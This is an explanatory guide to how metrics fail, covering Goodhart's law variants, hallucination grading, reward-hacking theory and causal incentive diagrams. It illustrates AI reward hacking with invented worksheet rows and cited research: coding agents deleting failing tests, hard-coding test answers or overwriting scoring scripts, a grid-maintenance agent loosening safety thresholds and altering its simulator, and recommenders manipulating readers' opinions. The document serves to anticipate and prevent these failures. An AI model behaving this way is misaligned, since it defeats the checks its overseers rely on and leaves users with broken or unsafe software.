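The researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. No hospital reached 46.5 per cent by changing its algorithm. The swaps also relied on the illnesses patients had during the year, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

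The new models are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained them in the same way, on the same hospital's data, and changed only what they predicted. The share of Black patients among those selected was nearly twice as high with the chronic-conditions model as with the cost model. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model, which is a small loss if the intended outcome is care for the sickest.

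The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school of one of the researchers. The researchers and the manufacturer built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. It cut the bias by 86 per cent according to that article, and by 84 per cent according to the news site HealthExec. The health-research foundation NIHCM explains that bias was measured as the number of extra chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients at the same score. The result concerns the retrained model's scores and doesn't show what happened to patients afterwards. The researchers later offered other developers free help with removing bias. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses the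 case to illustrate a question about whether what a model predicts is a suitable proxy for patients' needs.

### Grading that rewards a guess

The health score poorly tracked the outcome it was meant to measure. A metric can also fail because of a detail of how it is calculated, such as the score a system gets for declining to answer.

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. A model can't work out facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict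 that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

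Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. This is true even of a birthday guessed at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An abstention still scores 0, so answering pays when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

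Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), or p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel, leaving p > t. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, apparently by mistake; a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score, usual grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
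|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could earn less than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding another test for hallucination, because a developer who trains a more cautious model for the new test would lose points on all the others.

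OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the penalties to the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
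| Points with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any substantial penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. Both models would still have scored lower than a model that always abstained. But the comparison applies the penalties after the models answered, and a model might answer differently if it knew about them.

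The arithmetic is correct, but the claim that grading *causes* models to keep hallucinating is less certain because it assumes that developers select and train models to do well on these benchmarks. That assumption is plausible given how much attention leaderboards get, but the two OpenAI models differ in many ways besides grading. Kalai and colleagues also reproduce a chart in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This fits their account, but the chart doesn't separate the effect of grading from that of the rest of the training.

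Later experiments suggest that rewriting the rule isn't enough to change what a model does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that a 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper keeps the same break-even point but restates the rule so that an abstention earns t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Four leading models abstained more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains.

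Moon tested the rule on twelve versions of small open models, saved at different stages of training. At t = 0.75, all twelve also did worse than they would have by always abstaining. Adding one line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they hardly responded to the threshold.

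These were small models, and larger ones may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models' confidence does influence whether they answer, based on experiments in which they could decline multiple-choice questions. *I-CALM* (2026) extends the idea from benchmarks to products by stating the payoffs in the prompt. But Moon also cites a result in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of questions when the threshold was only 10 per cent. On the form, a threshold written into a benchmark therefore belongs under "exact quantity", while the optimiser line still has to show whether anyone trains or selects models to follow it.

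### Advice on choosing a metric

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics, comparing the numbers with people's own accounts, and involving those whom the system affects most. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The Japanese company SoftBank measures performance over three time horizons, which makes it harder to improve short-term results at the expense of later ones. People's accounts can also show that a metric is misleading. When England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times, official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they were.

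Extra metrics can share a weakness. Manheim notes that testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop cheating. Thomas and Uminsky advise against combining several metrics into one score, but training an AI system generally requires a single number to improve. A developer who wants four measures to count therefore has to give each a weight, and the weights belong under "exact quantity". Manheim is more open to combined scores, which can be harder to game, but warns that they can hide differences between groups. The combined label for the health score reduced bias, which the researchers could tell because they compared results for Black and White patients.

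Keeping the metric secret is another option, since nobody can deliberately game a metric they don't know about. Kalai and colleagues, however, want their threshold disclosed. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model does better, and neither can adapt. An examiner can address both concerns by publishing the scoring rule and keeping the questions secret. Manheim warns that secrets leak with repeated use, so the questions need replacing.

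Manheim also suggests rewarding a satisfactory level instead of the highest possible one. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a target has less reason to harass customers than one who earns more with every sale. But a limit can turn into a target. After regulators capped the working hours of flight crews, airlines tried to schedule staff as close to the cap as possible. When no metric is good enough to tie pay to, a company can still use one to spot problems, for instance to find employees who need a mentor.

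Before adopting any metric, designers should imagine how people might game it and set a date for reviewing it. All this advice rests mainly on examples, and the evidence that metrics go wrong is much stronger than the evidence that a particular remedy works. Some remedies also conflict. For example, randomising the weights makes a metric harder to exploit, but people may think it unfair.

### Signs of a badly described metric

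A completed form can still be too vague to use. These are signs that the team should go back to it:

- Two people calculate the metric from the same records and get different answers.
- The intended outcome is the metric in other words, as in "high engagement shows that users are engaged".
- The links contain a correlation but no explanation of why one thing leads to the next.
- Nobody has checked whether the links hold equally well for different groups of people.
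- The main evidence for the metric is that the system scores well on it, as when the health score predicted costs accurately.
- The form leaves out what the system scores for doing nothing or admitting that it doesn't know.
- The training program is the only optimiser listed, although bonuses or launch decisions also depend on the number.
- The counting stops before the harm could appear.
- Members of the team give different answers when asked what the metric is for.

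The last of these, conflict between people's goals, is the hardest to repair. Manheim notes that when people want incompatible things, there may be no metric that tracks all their goals, and a compromise that ignores the conflict can create incentives that make no sense. A more exact formula won't help. The team has to agree on the intended outcome first, or record the disagreement and analyse the metric separately against each goal.

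## Listing the behaviours a metric rewards

After describing the metric, the analyst can list the behaviours that would raise it, including unwanted ones. The usual starting point is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure from people who use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its better-known wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

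Goodhart's law covers every way a measure can fail, so it is too general for a worksheet. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, and an analyst can use each one as a prompt. The paper is not about FMEA, so turning its mechanisms into questions and worksheet rows combines two published methods.

The running example is a coding agent, a language model that edits a company's software and runs its tests. Its developers train it to maximise the share of tests its code passes. The intended outcome is software that does what its users need. All the worksheet rows for this agent are invented.

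### Four ways for a measure to fail

In the regressional variant, the measure is the outcome plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones. The analyst asks how a piece of work could score well by luck. A test suite checks perhaps a few hundred of the countless cases users will produce, and some faulty patches (proposed code changes) fail only in cases it doesn't check. If the agent writes fifty patches and keeps the one that passes the most tests, it will tend to favour such patches. This can happen without the agent trying to trick anyone, and Manheim and Garrabrant argue that it is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

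The extremal variant arises when people check a measure under ordinary conditions and then push it far outside them. The measure may have been only an approximation, which gets worse further from the cases used to build it. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when an instrument built for moderate winds reads too low in a gale. The analyst therefore asks what could produce a score higher than any seen so far. When people wrote the code, passing the tests was a fair sign that it worked, because hardly anyone would write a program that recognises each test and returns a stored answer. An agent under strong training can get a perfect score that way. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in learned reward models. Strong optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, and superficial signs of quality then dominate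 the score.

In the causal variant, somebody acts on a correlation and the action breaks it. For example, students who do well on one test may also do well on another, but if a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills, the two scores will probably correlate less. In the crudest form, somebody changes the measure directly, as when a teacher alters the grades. To find these failures, the analyst can go through the "links" line of the metric form and ask what could change the number without changing the outcome. A coding agent that can edit the tests, for example, could delete the ones that fail.

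Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a more dangerous case. An agent maintains the software that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent scores well on both measures while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

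Rewarding intermediate steps can also encourage unwanted behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes it optimal to stay at that step and never reach the goal. Similarly, a coding agent that received a small reward for each test it fixed might score highest by breaking tests and then fixing them.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals causes the collapse. That person may know how the measure will be used and arrange for the selection to serve their own ends. Or the people in charge may create the problem by offering an incentive. This is called the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The analyst asks who else gains from a high score. If a company buys whichever coding agent does best on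 a published set of tests, every supplier has a reason to train on those tests.

| Variant | Question for the analyst | Failure mode | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | How could work score well by luck? | The agent keeps a patch whose bug no test reaches | The program fails on ordinary but untested input |
| Extremal | What could produce a score higher than any seen so far? | The code recognises test inputs and returns stored answers | The program works only on the tested inputs |
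| Causal | What could move the number without moving the outcome? | The agent deletes failing tests | Known bugs reach users, and later changes go unchecked |
| Adversarial | Who else gains from a high score? | A supplier trains the agent on the buyer's tests | The company buys a weaker agent than the score suggests |

The distinction between the causal and adversarial variants depends on whom the analyst treats as a separate party. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher altering grades as causal if the teacher uses the measure, and as adversarial if someone else uses it to steer the teacher. An agent that deletes its own tests could fit either variant, and it needs only one row.

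An analyst can sometimes identify the rewarded behaviour from the scoring rule alone. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on models for legal reasoning, proves that when a reward depends on surface features and carries no penalty for abstaining, the best policy is never to commit to an answer. A model trained on such a reward wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and remained non-committal. Kalai and colleagues traced the opposite behaviour, guessing, to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. An analyst could have predicted either behaviour by working out what a system scores for declining to answer.

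### Several optimisers at once

A company may run many coding agents on software that its staff and suppliers also work on, and that attackers may be interested in. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes five further failures that arise in such settings.

| Failure | What happens | Example with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
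| Accidental steering | Separate actions combine in a way that at least one party did not anticipate | Each agent adds a short delay so that its own tests pass reliably, and together the delays make the product too slow to use |
| Coordination failure | Parties with compatible goals get in each other's way | Agents reserve more test servers than they need, and everyone waits |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits gaps in another party's model of the system | An attacker publishes a free component that makes common tests pass and contains a hidden flaw |
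| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A competitor posts fake bug reports that the agent learns from |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on | An intruder edits the scoring script |

Accidental steering is the easiest to overlook, because an analyst who examines one agent at a time finds only harmless changes. Even simple software can cause it. Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon whose interaction drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. He calls the list "conceptually complete", but acknowledges that its examples mostly involve two parties and that more specific failures may appear with more parties.

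### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional variant allows a simple calculation. Let G be the outcome and M the score, both measured from their averages, with M = G + error. If the outcome and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected outcome for a piece of work with score m is

expected G = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. For normal variables, the expected outcome is linear in m, with a slope equal to the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of the outcome, the covariance equals Var(G), and the variance of M equals Var(G) plus the variance of the error. The slope is therefore the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in outcome.

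If the outcome and the error have equal variance, the share is one half, and a score of 4 predicts an outcome of 2. If the error's variance is a quarter of the outcome's, the same score predicts 3.2. If it is four times the outcome's, the prediction is 0.8.

Under these assumptions, selecting for higher scores still improves the expected outcome. With equal variances, a score of 4 predicts an outcome of 2, and a score of 8 predicts an outcome of 4, although the gap between score and outcome also doubles. The danger is that people mistake the 8 for the expected outcome. A fresh set of tests of the same quality would expose this mistake, because the luck would not carry over and the expected new score would be 4.

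Independence is a strong assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it for the normal case. If c is the covariance between outcome and error, the fraction becomes

(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(error) + 2c).

c could be negative if the agent worked on passing the tests instead of improving the code. With invented values of 1 for the outcome's variance, 4 for the error's variance and −1.5 for c, the fraction is −0.25, and a score of 4 predicts an outcome one unit below average. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out such cases by assuming that the outcome varies more than the error. The fraction is then positive, and selecting for a higher score keeps improving the outcome.

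### When large errors are common

The calculation also depends on large errors being very rare. If both variances are 1, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to come from an outcome of 2 and an error of 2 as from an outcome of 0 and an error of 4. If errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, very large ones are much more common, and a single huge error can be the most likely explanation for a high score.

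El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what follows. In one of their cases, the outcome lies anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the independent error follows a power law, whose probability density falls in proportion to x^−β. Suppose a selector keeps only candidates that score at least m, for a large m. Those with outcome g then have an average score of

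m + (m − g) / (β − 2).

With m = 10 and β = 3.5, the selected candidates' scores average 16.7 for worthless candidates (g = 0) and 16.0 for perfect ones (g = 1). A worthless candidate needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and under a power law, errors tend to overshoot by more when the required error is larger. Within the selected group, a higher score is therefore slight evidence of a worse candidate. As selection gets stricter, the expected outcome rises at first and then falls back to that of a random pick.

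Selection does less harm under other distributions. When the error is exponential, selection beyond a certain point is useless but harmless. When both the outcome and the error are normal, the correlation among the top scorers declines extremely slowly.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a rough limit on how selective one can be. If score and outcome have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits don't apply to every metric. If the outcome has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the score remains an excellent guide. In one simulation where the error had the heavier tail, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million, although the rule would have put the limit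 near one in 256.

The errors in a coding agent's score may well be heavy-tailed if an exploit is available. A patch can pass a few extra tests by luck, but one that overwrites the scoring script passes all of them, however bad the code is. The analyst should therefore ask whether any single trick could raise the whole score. If one could, the formula for normally distributed errors can't be used to interpret a high score.

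Majka and El-Mhamdi sort the possibilities into four cases, according to what happens as selection becomes ever stricter.

| Case | Correlation of score and outcome among those selected | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
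| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result for normal variables is the benign case. They call an effect strong when score and outcome are negatively correlated among the top scorers. Their power-law example is strong by that definition but only weak by the newer one, because the outcome falls to its average rather than its minimum.

Majka and El-Mhamdi get a strong effect in the newer sense by constructing a case in which poor outcomes tend to come with large errors. The expected outcome then approaches zero, the lowest possible value. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. An analyst who knows that large errors are rare therefore can't rule out harm without also knowing which outcomes they come with.

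### When proxies fail

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In their example, a robot has three equally important rooms to clean. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with those two clean. Roughly, the reward in this example can safely omit rooms as long as the omitted rooms together matter no more than any single room it counts.

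Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that when an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all behaviours identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if two non-constant rewards rank behaviours differently, some shift in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Less trivial unhackable pairs are guaranteed to exist only if the analyst restricts the agent to a finite set of behaviours, at least two of them genuinely different.

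The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current ones. It also counts every reversal, however small or improbable. An analyst can therefore assume that a pass rate is hackable and concentrate on which behaviours would do real damage. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which suits this purpose better. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the behaviour that maximises the proxy is worse than a reference, such as the system already in use.

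#### What the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies metrics that omit some of what people care about. In its recommender example, value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The attributes compete for limited attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If none can fall below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with 5 for each. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

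"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the optimisation settles down, every attribute the metric omits ends at its lowest possible value. It also proves that optimising any fixed, incomplete metric eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if, roughly, no change can continue indefinitely without becoming impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The model assumes that more of each attribute is always better, that all attributes draw on shared resources, and that the system pushes the metric as high as it will go.

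*Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper by Neth, argues that the condition is too weak, because it describes only what would happen if the floor were low enough, and the actual floor may prevent a disaster. The paper also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get. In one of Neth's examples, the world contains happiness and beauty, and the metric counts only happiness. Maximising the metric reduces beauty to zero and leaves a total value of about 4.25, which is an improvement if the world started with 2 of each and a loss if it started with 3 of each.

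Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Under Minimal Balance, the best state has at least one feature the metric omits above its minimum, so maximising the metric does not reach it. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any state in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than the present. Maximising the metric is then worse than doing nothing.

An analyst can apply Actual Balance by asking, for each thing the metric omits, whether any gain in the metric could make up for losing it entirely. For the coding agent, the omissions include security, speed and readability. Slightly less readable code may be acceptable in exchange for fewer bugs. But no pass rate would make up for a bank's software having no security, so security needs its own row.

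These are long-run results and do not show when the harm would begin. Neth also points out that the model does not directly cover every kind of proxy, and *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) mentions the same limitation. For example, a metric can include everything that matters but get the weights wrong, as when a pass rate counts a spelling test and a payment test equally.

#### Proxies that help at first

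A metric may serve people well for months before it starts to hurt them. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically, treating every possible behaviour as a point in a many-sided solid and the proxy metric and the true reward as two directions. Training moves the agent in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn along it, after which the true reward may fall.

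The experiments testing this used small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That is frequent enough to worry about, but it isn't an estimate for real products, because their rewards aren't randomly generated.

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop training. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which designers would have to estimate. With a correct limit, it prevented the fall in every experiment. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent depending on the environment. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails.

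Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information designers can give about what they want, an agent that optimises a suitable proxy to a limited extent can do better than an agent that knows nothing. The proof assumes that the sets of behaviours and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed behaviours may turn out better than others. It shows that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but not how to find them.

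### Telling a complete list from a thin one

No list of behaviours will be strictly complete. Marklund and colleagues argue that designers can usually patch a reward once they have found a particular failure, but that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Their supporting theorem concerns an extremely capable agent with a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. It also assumes, unrealistically, that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. They relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but the value of one group still gives no information about the others. An ordinary coding agent is far from meeting these conditions, but its analyst faces a smaller version of the same problem.

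Analysts can realistically aim to apply every prompt to every metric on the form, including those used for launch decisions and bonuses. If a prompt produces nothing, the analyst should write down why, because an empty cell could mean that nobody thought about it. A colleague can check a stated reason, such as "No adversarial row, because only our own staff see the tests."

A row such as "The agent games the tests" is too vague to trace or test, whereas an engineer can look for "The agent's code suppresses every error message, so no test registers a failure". A list is probably incomplete if every row describes the model rather than a supplier, a manager or a user. It is also incomplete if the score falls in every row, because the team has then found only ordinary failures.

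The analyst can also check whether the team's rows would have covered behaviours like those in past incidents. Manheim cites a catalogue by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, which includes a program that returned an empty list because an empty list counts as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the target output. A second group could work from the same metric form without seeing the first group's rows. If it produces many new rows, the first group stopped too early.

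### From conceivable to likely

Many of the behaviours you list using these prompts will never occur. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and even in the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, about four in five runs showed no fall.

Training produces a behaviour only if several conditions hold. For example, in the row where the agent deletes failing tests, the agent must have permission to change the test files. It must also try deletion at least occasionally during training, because a reward can't reinforce something that never happens. Deletion must score better than the alternatives, including fixing the code. If the scoring script counts a missing test as a failure, deletion gains nothing. Finally, the gain must outweigh any penalty for drifting from the starting model.

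The analyst can record these conditions in an extra column so the team can check them before assigning an occurrence score. A lack of failures early in training is weak evidence that a metric will keep working, since it can work well at first and fail under more optimization pressure. If a condition doesn't hold today, the row should stay on the list with the reason noted, because the next version of the agent may, for example, have permission to edit the tests.

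## Testing for an incentive with a causal diagram

An analyst can easily misjudge whether a behaviour raises the score when it could do so only through a long chain of events, as when a news site changes what its readers believe. Drawing that chain as a causal influence diagram can rule out some incentives before anyone runs an experiment. People first used influence diagrams to make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a trained system will do.

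### Nodes and arrows

The diagram has three kinds of node, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines in the usual way. Chance nodes describe the environment, decision nodes are the agent's choices, and utility nodes are the quantities the agent maximises. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the second is a decision node, the agent observes the first before choosing. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

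Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, give the example of a Mr Jones who decides whether to water his lawn. He has seen the weather forecast and knows whether his newspaper has arrived. The arrows are:

- weather → forecast → sprinkler → greenness of the grass
- weather → greenness of the grass
- newspaper → sprinkler.

The sprinkler is the decision and the greenness is the utility. The diagram contains no numbers, so an analyst who wants them needs a model that specifies how each node depends on chance and on the nodes with arrows into it. Many models fit the same diagram.

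### Response and control incentives

A variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some change to the variable would change the decision. Mr Jones should respond to the weather, through the forecast, but has no reason to respond to the newspaper, since it carries no information about the grass.

To find possible response incentives, the analyst first deletes the arrow into the decision from each observation that can't help once the other observations are known. A response incentive on X is possible exactly when a directed path still runs from X to the decision, following the arrows forwards.

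Some response incentives are welcome, such as one that makes a system stop when somebody presses its shutdown button, but others are not. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects grades. The predictor then has a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. It has none on gender, which is an input but doesn't affect grades in this example.

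The second kind is an *instrumental control incentive*, which concerns what an agent could gain by influencing something. Suppose the agent could choose X's value as if it had made a different decision, d, while everything else followed from its actual decision. If that would change the expected utility, X has a control incentive. In symbols, every optimal policy must satisfy

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

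where both averages take the agent's observations as given. A control incentive on X is possible only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility:

decision → … → X → … → utility.

Mr Jones has no control incentive on the weather, even if he might like to control it, because no arrow leads from his sprinkler to the weather. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same graphical condition applies to a formal definition of intention.

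### What a path proves

If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, then either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility. So no model that fits the diagram has a control incentive on X, whatever its parameters.

Finding a path proves much less. Everitt and colleagues show that at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) constructs one. In that model, every variable is 0 or 1 and each node on the path copies the one before it, so the utility equals the decision and the best decision is 1. Setting X to the value it would have had under a decision of 0 reduces the utility from 1 to 0, so the agent has a control incentive on X. The real system may be nothing like this model. A path also does not show how strong an incentive is or in which direction the agent would push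 X.

Both results apply to a single decision. An analyst can treat a whole policy as one decision, but then can't tell which step an incentive belongs to.

### A news recommender rewarded for clicks

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a content recommender whose reward is the number of clicks. For a news site, the arrows are:

- original opinions → model of those opinions → stories shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
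- stories shown → influenced opinions
- stories shown → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks.

"Stories shown" is the decision and "clicks" is the utility. One path runs stories shown → influenced opinions → clicks, so a control incentive on readers' opinions is possible. For example, emotional readers may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by showing stories that stir readers up. The original opinions have no control incentive, because a story can't change what a reader thought before seeing it.

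The invented numbers below show why the path alone doesn't establish whether there is an incentive. Balanced stories leave opinions moderate and inflammatory stories harden them. Cases A and B have the same diagram.

| Stories shown | Opinions | Clicks per 100 stories, case A | Clicks per 100 stories, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Moderate | 30 | 30 |
| Inflammatory | Hardened | 45 | 45 |
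| Inflammatory | Moderate | 25 | 45 |

In both cases the recommender gets the most clicks by showing inflammatory stories. We can test for a control incentive by keeping those stories but setting opinions to what they would have been after balanced ones. In case A, clicks fall from 45 to 25, so the recommender gains by hardening opinions. In case B, clicks stay at 45 because readers click on inflammatory stories whatever they believe. Opinions harden in case B too, but only as a side effect.

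Everitt and colleagues propose replacing actual clicks with the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions. The utility node becomes "predicted clicks", with arrows from the stories shown and from the model of original opinions. Stories still affect readers, so the arrow from stories to influenced opinions remains, but no arrow leads from influenced opinions to the utility. This removes the path that created the control incentive. The path from original opinions to the stories shown remains, so the recommender can still suit stories to each reader.

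In case A, the redesigned recommender compares 30 predicted clicks for balanced stories with 25 for inflammatory ones and chooses balanced stories. In case B, it compares 30 with 45 and keeps showing inflammatory stories.

### What the redesign costs

The redesign's first drawback is that it can reduce clicks. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a critique of the redesign, imagines a site that suggests five posts in turn to a user who leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks each cat post half the time. They click the first panda post only 40 per cent of the time, but if they do, they click every later one. Five cat posts bring about 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 2. The redesigned recommender leaves the acquired taste out of its calculation, so it scores the panda posts at about 0.66 clicks and shows cats.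 The site loses more than half its clicks, and some users miss out on something they would have come to like. The redesign removes the incentive to create harmless tastes along with the incentive to manipulate people.

The second drawback concerns training data. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier stories on the reader, so *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests learning it from one post per user, or assuming that posts don't affect each other. The commenter objects that the assumption is false in practice and that one post per user would leave very little data. Recommendations could then become much worse, even when judged by user satisfaction.

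A model of earlier opinions also goes out of date. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat the redesign as one of several ways to leave a chosen path out of the objective. Freezing opinions at their starting point works if those opinions would have changed little anyway. Otherwise, designers can estimate how opinions would have developed under a recommender they trust. In a simulated recommender, these methods slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. However, the simulation supplied the users' preferences, which a real site would have to estimate.

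Designers face a similar trade-off with coding agents. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the tests to the later reward for code, and the agent learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Their alternative, *MONA*, rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. This cuts the path, and in the experiment the agent stopped writing trivial tests and produced better code. But an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and the paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems.

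### How the influence can return

Even if the diagram is right, removing a system's incentive to influence something doesn't remove its influence. In the simulation by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. They conclude that removing a control incentive makes a system safe only if the thing it affects is "stable", which is hard to prove. Stable here means that actions not aimed at the thing are unlikely to do harm.

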